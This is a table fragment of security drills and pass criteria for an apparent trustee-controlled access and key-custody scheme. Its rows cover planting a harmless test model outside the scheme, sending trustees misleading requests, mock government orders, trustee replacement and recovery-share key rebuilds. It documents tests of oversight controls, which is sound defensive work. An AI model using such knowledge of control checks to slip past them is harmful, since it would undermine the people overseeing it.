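| Have the company's security team hide a harmless test model outside the scheme | The trust's staff find it within 30 days |
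| Send the trustees an invented request with an important fact missing | They notice the gap or refuse |
| Replace a trustee for a day | The old token stops working at once, and the alternate's token works the same day |
| Simulate a contested replacement of the trustees | Pending requests lapse, customers keep their access, and the new tokens stay inactive for the full delay |
| Deliver a mock government order to one trustee | She reaches an independent lawyer within two hours and releases nothing before getting advice |
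| Rehearse an emergency repair on a test system | Engineers finish within an hour, every trustee gets an alert, and the permission ends after 24 hours |
| Rebuild a test key from the recovery shares | The required number of holders succeed, and one fewer fail |
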